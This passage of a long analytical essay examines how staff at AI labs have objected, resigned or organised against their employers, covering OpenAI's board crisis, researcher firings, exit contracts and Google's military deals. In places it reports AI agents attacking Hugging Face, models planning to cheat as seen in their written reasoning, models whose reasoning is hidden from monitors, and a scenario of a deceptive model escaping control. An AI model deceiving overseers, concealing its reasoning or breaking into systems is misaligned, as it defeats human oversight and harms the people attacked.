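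Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Almost the entire staff had signed a letter calling for his return and the board's resignation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo stayed on. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. In March 2024 Altman rejoined the board after an outside investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

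How much any of this had to do with scaling is still disputed. Shear, who had no part in the firing, wrote at the time that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Much of what has come out since concerns honesty. Sutskever had reportedly listed 20 occasions on which he believed Altman had misled executives. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit, Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not ruling on whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

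Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety checks, though. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board of directors had "voiced extreme concern" that the company was releasing ChatGPT without telling them. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article, reports that Sutskever told three directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI".

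The directors most likely wanted a chief executive they could oversee, and some of them probably cared so much about oversight because they expected the technology to become dangerous. None of this evidence shows them asking Altman to stop or slow a particular model. If the staff revolt had failed, OpenAI might well have gone on scaling under someone else.

The board also failed to explain itself. Murati had serious complaints about Altman, yet she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). The directors were asking hundreds of employees to accept a serious threat to their company and the value of their shares, based on one vague sentence. A detailed public account might have exposed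 the directors to a lawsuit, but it might also have won over people like Murati, who already knew part of the story. The directors were the most senior objectors at any frontier lab and had the legal authority to get their way, but they lost because the lab could not run without people who disagreed with them.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

Sutskever lost his board seat but still officially led OpenAI's Superalignment team. He and Jan Leike had set it up in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Later accounts often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which is a much bigger promise. If the company's supply then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total.

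OpenAI seems not to have kept even the smaller promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing several people who knew the team's work, that the team's budget never came close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike said publicly that the team had been "struggling for compute". Outsiders could not check the figure, because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its chips between teams. The company had set no schedule, so managers could refuse any single request and still say the full amount would come later.

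Sutskever and Leike both announced their departures in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time and had reached a breaking point, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In a statement that investingLive reproduced, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under its current leaders. He had voted to fire one of those leaders six months earlier, so his statement is hard to interpret. He may have changed his mind or wanted to leave on good terms, and people who still own shares in a company have reason to be polite about it.

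Within days OpenAI closed the team and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". In principle that could spread safety work more widely, but it also meant that nobody could point to a budget for it any longer. By Transformer's count, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had left in the preceding months, including the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Three of the ten researchers and other substantive contributors to a December 2023 post about the team's grants remained. By the end of the month, OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee, whose initial members included Altman, and said that it had begun training its next frontier model.

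Leike went to Anthropic to run a similar team, and Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. Again the objectors kept their influence over the field but lost it at the lab they had objected to. Preparedness, the team responsible for judging whether OpenAI's models were dangerous, also changed leaders. OpenAI reassigned its head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and his successor later stepped down, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

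In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever and apparently had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. He says the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document about safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also says he had sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI's defences against espionage were inadequate. According to him, the company told him explicitly that this memo was a main reason he was fired rather than given a warning. OpenAI has said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

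Aschenbrenner agrees that he shared a document outside the company, and OpenAI agrees that he raised concerns about security. They disagree about which of these led OpenAI to fire him, and the public has seen neither the document nor OpenAI's internal reasoning. Many researchers share drafts with outsiders, so a company that wants to fire a critic can often find a breach, though a critic who has broken a rule can also blame his dismissal on his criticism.

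### The three dismissals of October 2026

The same question came up again, with higher stakes, on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Their main concern was the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. People can read it and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. OpenAI's investigators relied on these records to work out how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve this way of monitoring models, and their co-authors included Wang and senior people from several labs. A lab can design a model to do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down, which may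 make the model more capable but would leave its overseers much less to read.

Balesni wanted the labs to agree not to build models like that. In August he and some colleagues wrote a proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had drafted a similar plan. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his own version. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and argued internally that METR was getting too little access. Wang helped promote "pacing", a deliberate slowing of frontier development, and signed the July letter calling for it. All three spoke bluntly in public. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI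 did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called the report "confused". OpenAI then began looking for the source. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected that Greenblatt had passed on the leak, and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

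OpenAI says the three researchers broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, NPR via KJZZ). The company had not approved Signal for work, but a spokeswoman said using it was not the only reason for the firings. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* notes that OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

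The researchers deny ever sharing confidential information with outsiders, and say that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak says a manager told him he was being fired over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni says he heard that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Wang, however, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She also says that in September she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for firing Wang especially unclear.

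Little has come out since to settle the matter. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information. Scott Alexander later wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the leak accusations "now seem to be false", and that OpenAI had most likely been angry about the leak and punished people near it. He is in touch with people organising lab staff and may know more than he wrote, but he gave no evidence.

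OpenAI's account has some support. An employer that is looking for a leak and finds that employees have deleted messages to the suspected go-between cannot verify their denials, and some companies would fire them for the deletions alone. The researchers can point to the timing, the lack of written reasons, and the fact that OpenAI picked out three of its most active advocates for outside scrutiny. But there is no sign that OpenAI went after its other signatories of the July letter, which counts against a simple purge of critics. Alexander's guess could be right without a real leak or a plan to silence anyone, because staff who talk to auditors all day are the first people a security team will suspect when a secret gets out. Balesni himself said that part of him hoped it was just a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

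Whatever the motive, the firings affected the people who remained. Korbak said former colleagues were telling him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. An outside evaluator working inside the company learns much less if staff are afraid to speak.

On 8 October the three published a letter asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups. A research leader at OpenAI told employees that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. OpenAI has since described a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Anthropic's deal with METR excludes model architectures,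 which the company considers too likely to leak. A model's architecture determines whether it writes its reasoning down, so auditors may learn of the kind of change Balesni feared only after a lab has made it.

### Where the successes would be

Researchers, journalists and courts are more likely to record opposition that failed than opposition that worked, so these cases may overstate the risk of losing your job for opposing a lab's leaders from inside. Dismissals lead to angry posts and lawsuits produce sworn testimony, but nobody has a reason to call a reporter when a manager reads a memo and quietly postpones an experiment.

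The distortion could be large. Suppose that staff at a lab raise 100 serious objections in a year and managers accept 60 of them. If outsiders eventually hear about half of the failures but only one in 30 of the successes, they will know of 20 failures and two successes, and will conclude that objecting works about 9% of the time, when the true rate in this invented example is 60%. There is also a bias in the other direction, because many failed objections are as invisible as successful ones, such as when an employee gets no reply and gives up.

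Some of these failures included partial successes. Amodei opposed the plan to raise money from governments, and OpenAI dropped it, although 龙 attributes this to Microsoft's arrival as an investor. He and his sister also kept Brockman off the language-model project after she offered to step down as its co-leader rather than accept him. This was a clear win by someone the project needed, but it only affected who would scale the models and did not slow the scaling.

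The most interesting possible victory for internal opposition is recent. In the same week that it fired the three researchers, OpenAI scrapped the planned launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Somebody at OpenAI ran the tests, reported bad results and presumably recommended against release. That person may have fought for weeks or met no resistance. It would count as a victory for internal opposition only if there was a fight, and outsiders can't tell whether there was. Withholding a finished model is also a smaller concession than not training the next one.

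Similar arguments are going on now. In November Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. According to Mint's summary, both researchers and executives were divided over whether to keep developing the most advanced models, and some researchers wanted to pause training. If some executives have doubts, some objections now have a sympathetic audience, which Amodei's did not.

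All four cases also come from one company, OpenAI, whose history has been unusually public, with a failed coup and a trial that put its executives under oath. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may handle dissent better, or may keep it quieter. The best evidence would be a full list of the objections staff raised at each lab and what managers did about them. The closest thing is the quarterly report to directors that SB 53 requires, which labs do not have to publish.

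## What has resigning in protest cost, and what has it achieved?

People who resign in protest usually explain why in public, so their results are easier to judge than those of colleagues who object quietly. The clearest change any of them has won at a frontier lab came in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement and the resulting publicity made the company stop using former employees' shares to keep them quiet.

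### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit contract

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance and forecasting AI progress. He told New York Magazine that he tried to change the company from inside, but found that its leaders were very good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed and then doing nothing (interviews summarised in Chinese in Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, 2026). He resigned in April 2024 because he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly", according to his statement in the New York Post (2024).

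OpenAI gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release. Those who signed promised never to criticise the company and could not reveal that they had made the promise. If employees refused, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, and he wrote on the forum LessWrong that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

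The terms had stayed hidden because most of the people who knew them had signed them. Kokotajlo mentioned online that he had given up his equity to stay free to talk. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, published the terms. Sutskever and Leike had left that same week, and people were already asking why former OpenAI staff said so little. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within about a week of her first article, OpenAI released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual and told them it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

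Piper's documents probably mattered as much as his refusal. The complaint was also unusually easy to win. People didn't have to believe in superintelligence to think it wrong for a company to take back earned pay from those who wouldn't promise to stay quiet. The clause also threatened employees who loved the company but expected to leave one day, and OpenAI could drop it without giving up any chips or delaying a model. The case therefore shows that a resignation can change a lab's conduct when the complaint is specific and the change is easy for the lab to make, but it is much weaker evidence that a resignation can slow scaling.

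### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, where one of them still did. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

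1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and never punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

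OpenAI had largely granted the request about non-disparagement before the letter came out. Anthropic followed in July 2024, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company was removing such terms from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns.

The labs and lawmakers have only partly met the request for anonymous reporting. OpenAI's hotline and the internal channel that SB 53 requires are anonymous, but the signatories also wanted staff to be able to report to an independent organisation, and neither channel allows this.

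The record on open criticism is mixed. Anthropic kept employing Hubinger and Marks after their posts about extinction, while OpenAI's reasons for firing three employees in October are still disputed.

No major lab appears to have accepted the request to let employees publish confidential information when other channels have failed, and SB 53 does not clearly protect employees who do. The labs' objection is understandable, because each employee would decide for herself when those channels had failed, and a lab can't take back a secret once it is out.

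It is hard to say how much of this progress the letter caused. The exit contract has the clearest link to legislation. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements, and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the company about them a few weeks later. In 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which is still pending.

The letter described no particular incident. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the signatories accused OpenAI of hardball tactics and of racing recklessly to build AGI. Its headline refers to the lack of published evidence, which has weakened protest resignations ever since.

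### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a two-page letter. "The world is in peril," he wrote. He was worried about several interconnected crises, of which AI was only one, and said he had constantly felt pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he gave no specific reason for leaving. He also named no decision he wanted Anthropic to reverse.

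Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week in a New York Times essay because the company was putting advertisements into ChatGPT. She argued that people had confided in the chatbot about their health and relationships, and that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to exploit this and break its own rules. Readers could check her claim against what OpenAI did next, whereas Sharma's letter made no claim that readers could check or that Anthropic could answer. Tech Brew doubted that employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns" before disappearing would be the ones to stop the companies.

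Jacob Coxon's message in September was far blunter. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote that he had spent "the last three years doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic". Accounts of his career differ, partly because some readers took this to mean three years at Anthropic. He started at OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and left after four months. Pretraining is the text-prediction stage of training, so Coxon worked on capabilities and had no special role in safety.

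The Daily Wire mocked him as an entry-level employee who had become a whistleblower before he could find his way around the office. He was new to Anthropic, but he had already spent most of three years training models at its main rival. His short stay does limit what he could know about Anthropic's conduct. He told Axios that he had never seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. According to Huxiu, he made up his mind because of a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the plan for the coming year. He found that some of those involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, and expected even less from international cooperation.

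Coxon explained in Axios' *Scoop* that Anthropic's shares start to vest after six months and that he left two months before then, so he received none. He did not say what they would have been worth. Leaving without them helped him answer the charge that talk of extinction is advertising, because he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns OpenAI shares, so a cynic could say that he gains from harming a competitor, but he attacked both companies in the same post and was harsher about how little OpenAI's staff had grasped the stakes.

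Six days after Coxon's post, Bilal Chughtai announced that he had left Google DeepMind, where he had worked on AGI safety and alignment. He wrote on LinkedIn that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that capabilities were advancing much faster than alignment research. He asked the companies to coordinate, end the "manic race" and pace development so they could deal with the risks. The day before, his former chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that Anthropic's proposal to pace frontier development pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Asianet Newsable. Chughtai and Hassabis agreed, at least in public, that the industry should go more carefully, but they disagreed about whether to keep working at a frontier lab in the meantime.

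### What Coxon caused

Alberto writes in *The Singularity Paradox* that Coxon had never spoken publicly about AI before and that his resignation was his first post on X. Alberto counted 140 million views and more than 700,000 likes soon afterwards. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure is probably too high, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times. Even a small fraction of that number would be far more people than any researcher reaches with an internal memo.

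Coxon's message was much the same as Kokotajlo's two years earlier, which raises the question in Lichtenberg's (2026) headline, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. One likely answer is that colleagues with more standing backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", and Marks added that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Nolan treats these endorsements as the main difference from earlier resignations. Coxon also posted after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies, so readers already had an example in mind. Sharma had neither advantage in February, and his letter was more cryptic, so it's impossible to say which of these differences mattered most.

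The debate inside the labs had started well before 8 September, with the July letter and the training pauses that followed the summer's incidents. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

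The attack on Hugging Face contributed to Coxon's decision to resign, according to KJZZ. He also said that such warning shots had made slowdown agreements between American labs more viable, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Coxon can fairly be credited with some of what followed. Hubinger and Marks were replying to him, and probably wouldn't have written their posts that week otherwise. He also brought the subject to people who had never heard of the July letter. His effect on politicians is less clear. Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with him and promised to introduce a bill soon that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the same day that Sanders had already proposed legislation against superintelligent models, so Coxon may only have drawn attention to it.

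The most important event of those weeks was on 12 September, when Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" through independent evaluation, coordination between companies and international cooperation. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators more access. Amodei published only four days after Coxon, who may have affected the timing or tone of the proposal, but nothing made public so far shows that he caused it. Amodei also had the same incidents and the July letter to respond to, and a stock-market listing during which investors would ask about safety.

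There is also no public evidence that any lab cancelled a training run because he resigned. Nolan reported that OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* judged at the time that his departure alone would probably not lead to a slowdown, and this still looks right.

Coxon's critics thought the attention might do harm. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told Fortune (2026) that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he revealed no non-public information about their practices. Another critic said that such generalities would only raise public anxiety and lead to terrible policy. Krietzberg is right that Coxon revealed no such information, but a person can have good reason to resign over a company's direction even if it has broken no rule. The worry about policy is more serious, because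 Coxon mainly appealed to other lab researchers, and frightened members of the public learned little from him about what to ask their representatives for.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October after three and a half years there. He had led work on the company's safety framework and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 frontier model releases. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he argued in The Atlantic that labs should run like nuclear plants. In a nuclear plant or a busy airport, an occasional human mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster. At OpenAI, by his account, staff released models, found problems and then added protections, and were too busy with the next launch to consider deeper changes. Regulators could use his criticism as a basis for requirements.

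### Why they left, and what they miss

On 5 October New York Magazine published interviews with eight employees who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in different years. Some left because they feared losing control of the technology and some because they objected to military work, while others thought they could study unemployment and economic change better from outside. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, thought safety debates focused on either present-day bias or eventual extinction and neglected the painful economic transition in between.

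Most of them had known about the dangers when they joined, and some had joined because of them. According to Huxiu, they had lost trust in the companies and the people running them. Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI before joining and later leaving Anthropic, compared how the two companies justified building more powerful models. He said OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks but also needed to portray OpenAI and China as irresponsible to explain why it had to race.

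Kokotajlo calls this way of thinking "moral debt". A lab does something dangerous now to gain power and credibility, and promises to use them for good later, for example by supporting regulation. As long as competitors keep going, it can always find a reason to delay keeping its promise. The idea explains why people might stop trusting a sincere employer. It does not show that the lab will never keep its promise, and Anthropic's defenders could point to Amodei's September proposal as a first step towards doing so.

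The former employees described their losses more vividly than any wish to return. One interviewee compared leaving a lab to giving up citizenship. Kokotajlo remembered a researcher telling him that he was nothing now, and asking who would protect him. Coxon said staying had been a way to cope with feeling powerless, because at least he could watch the next model being trained. His only plan was to stop taking part, resign and tell people roughly why. But eight people who agreed to talk to a magazine are a poor guide to how common regret is. Someone who resigned, changed her mind and quietly took a job at another lab would have little reason to give an interview.

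### The costs of leaving

Kokotajlo risked far more money than he lost. He kept the $1.7 million, so his loss was the pay and shares he would have earned by staying. Coxon permanently lost his Anthropic shares but kept his OpenAI shares. A researcher with a mortgage and no existing wealth would find either choice harder, which may help explain why there are so few cases.

Resigning has harmed careers less than one might expect. Leike was soon running a similar team at Anthropic. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, which wants to audit frontier labs because, as he put it, companies should not grade their own homework. Coxon chose to leave the AI industry, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), and Sharma chose to pursue poetry. It is unclear whether another frontier lab would hire someone who had called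 the whole industry reckless.

The risk of being sued has mostly kept people quiet, though no frontier lab appears to have sued any of the people described here over what they said on leaving. OpenAI's retreat removed a promise not to criticise the company, but confidentiality agreements still apply after an employee leaves. These agreements probably explain some of the vagueness that critics complain about. Coxon could safely say what he feared, but if he had described the model that frightened him, Anthropic might well have sued him.

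Resignations also hurt the lab, and how much depends on who leaves. By August 2024, about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on AGI safety were still there, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo told the magazine that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". OpenAI lost people who knew how its models behaved and could have objected to later decisions. It could hire replacements, but they would need time to learn the systems and would have less standing with managers. Some of the people who left continued their safety work elsewhere, so the field lost less than OpenAI did. When Coxon left Anthropic, its safety teams lost a sympathetic colleague, but he also stopped doing capabilities research, which people who want to slow scaling would like to see less of.

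Those 14 or so departures would have put more pressure on OpenAI if people had left together and made a demand. Because the departures were spread over months, managers had time to reassign the work after each one. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that outside pressure works partly because labs fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", making it harder to keep and recruit people. He thinks people have achieved a remarkable amount in holding AI companies to account, given their modest effort. But he is counting journalists, advocates and employees who object from inside as well as people who quit, and the exit-contract affair best supports his view when all of them get credit.

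### Does leaving mean losing influence?

Kokotajlo is a counterexample to the common argument that people who resign lose their influence. After leaving OpenAI he founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group that forecasts AI development. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own research, races China and loses control of its models. In one ending the company slows down and people stay in control, though only a few of them hold the power. In the other, AI kills nearly everyone. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it. Kokotajlo probably wouldn't have reached him by writing memos as a governance researcher at OpenAI.

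He could also speak freely about OpenAI. In April 2025 he and 11 other former employees asked the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit to let them file a brief against OpenAI's plan to free its business from the non-profit's control. The old exit terms would have barred some of them from writing such a brief. In May, after pressure from several sources, including the former employees, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. It said it had decided this after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

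None of this gave Kokotajlo any say over what OpenAI trained. Vance's interest did not lead to a policy of slowing down, and President Trump has since dismissed fears of catastrophic AI as overblown. A forecaster outside the labs also sees new models later than the people who build them. *AI 2027* itself depends on an insider, since governments and the public learn of the danger when an employee leaks evidence to the New York Times that the company's most advanced model is deceiving it.

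Kokotajlo may also be an exception. He was already known for a detailed forecast of AI progress he wrote in 2021, before joining OpenAI, and news coverage of his refusal to sign brought him a much wider audience. He found funding and co-authors, and kept his shares. Most of the other safety researchers who left OpenAI the year he did have had a much smaller audience. His career shows that a researcher can leave without losing influence, but one with no public reputation and no project in mind shouldn't expect the same result.

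## When does collective pressure change what a lab does?

A lab can usually absorb the loss of one researcher. Suppose 20 people understand the code behind a large training run. If one quits, the other 19 can cover her work and teach her replacement. If ten quit together, the ten who stay have to do twice the work while teaching ten newcomers, and there may be parts of the system that none of them understands. The difficulty of replacing people rises much faster than the number who leave, so managers may bargain with ten critics even if they would happily lose one.

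It is also harder for a lab to disguise retaliation against a group. A lab can often find a rule that one critic has broken, but it would struggle to find a separate offence for each of 300 people who had signed the same letter. The first few people to join don't have this protection, because the group hasn't formed yet.

### Why a willing group may do nothing

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much depends on the first few people to act. He gave each member of a group a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. A threshold reflects what a person stands to lose as well as what she wants. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to strike before joining than teachers with tenure would. A lab researcher on a work visa is in a similar position to a teacher without tenure.

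His best-known example has 100 people in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99 and one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 has now seen somebody act, so she joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks but nobody joins in, so a nearly identical crowd produces one rioter instead of 100.

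In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the group whose threshold is *x* or less, and let *r* be the share already acting. At the next step the share acting is *F*(*r*), and participation stops growing once *F*(*r*) = *r*, which happens at 1% in the altered crowd.

Silence in a lab is therefore poor evidence that its staff are content. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe an extreme case in which everyone has a threshold of one, meaning that each person would act as soon as one other person did. Nobody goes first, so nobody acts. They also found that real groups may be less fragile than those in Granovetter's model. When they let the simulated people act slightly at random, a few joined before their thresholds had been met, and this was often enough to carry the others past a gap in the thresholds.

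Staff can avoid relying on luck by signing a pledge that binds only once enough others have signed. In Granovetter's stalled crowd, three signatures would be enough. The instigator and the two people with threshold 2 could each promise to act if the other two did. Once all three were acting, the person with threshold 3 would join, then the person with threshold 4, and eventually all 100. None of the three would be exposed before the pledge took effect.

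If the pledge takes effect after too few signatures, cautious people will not sign, but if it requires too many, it may never take effect. The threshold also has to allow for signatories backing out. Someone trustworthy has to hold the names until enough people have signed. The pledge has to commit signatories to a specific action, such as stopping work on a particular run on Monday, rather than just express deep concern.

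### Google's staff win, then lose

In September 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. The following April about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that a dozen employees resigned. An unnamed source in The Jerusalem Post's *Google plans not to renew military deal protested by employees* gave higher figures of more than 6,400 signatures and at least 13 resignations.

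The staff won within about two months. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told them the contract would lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She also said Google would not pursue similar contracts, according to a celebratory email to the signatories described in BNN Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). Google then published AI principles that ruled out building weapons.

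In 2025 Google dropped that commitment. On 27 April 2026, more than 560 employees published a letter urging Pichai to refuse a classified deal with the Pentagon. Google signed it at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal lets the military use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are only advisory, and the government can ask Google to adjust the safety settings. In a statement that Gizmodo reprinted, Google replied that it was proud to support national security and still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

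The first campaign was larger, with about seven times as many signatures as the second. The second also had worse timing. In 2018 staff objected to a contract that Google could finish and quietly decline to renew, while the 2026 letter came out only hours before the company signed. By then OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms (Fortune, 2026), so the Pentagon had other suppliers. Google's managers could also see what might happen if they refused, because the Trump administration had blacklisted Anthropic in February as a risk to the national supply chain after it would not drop its restrictions.

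Google had also shown that it would fire protesters. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its New York and Sunnyvale offices over Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week, and the protesters' group says the total eventually reached about 50, according to HR News. Google said they had physically disrupted its offices, while some of those fired said they had barely been involved. Google is large enough to replace 50 employees easily, and the publicity did not stop it from firing them.

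Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind over the 2026 deal, argues in Transformer that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, although 560 signatures had not stopped it. Turner guesses from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean made no such threat. That is weak evidence, since Dean might have made the threat and Google might not have believed him. But Turner is probably right that a lab cares more about who is threatening to leave than about how many people have signed.

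Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon drone-swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. No public evidence shows that staff pressure caused the withdrawal. The decision suggests that Google still found it easier to refuse a specific weapon than to put binding limits on general access to its models.

### An organiser's view of petitions

Sofia Liguori used machine learning at DeepMind in London to route electricity more efficiently through power grids. She joined the union effort there and helped to organise a demonstration outside the office in February 2026. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). By then she had decided that petitions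 were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview quoted by HR News.

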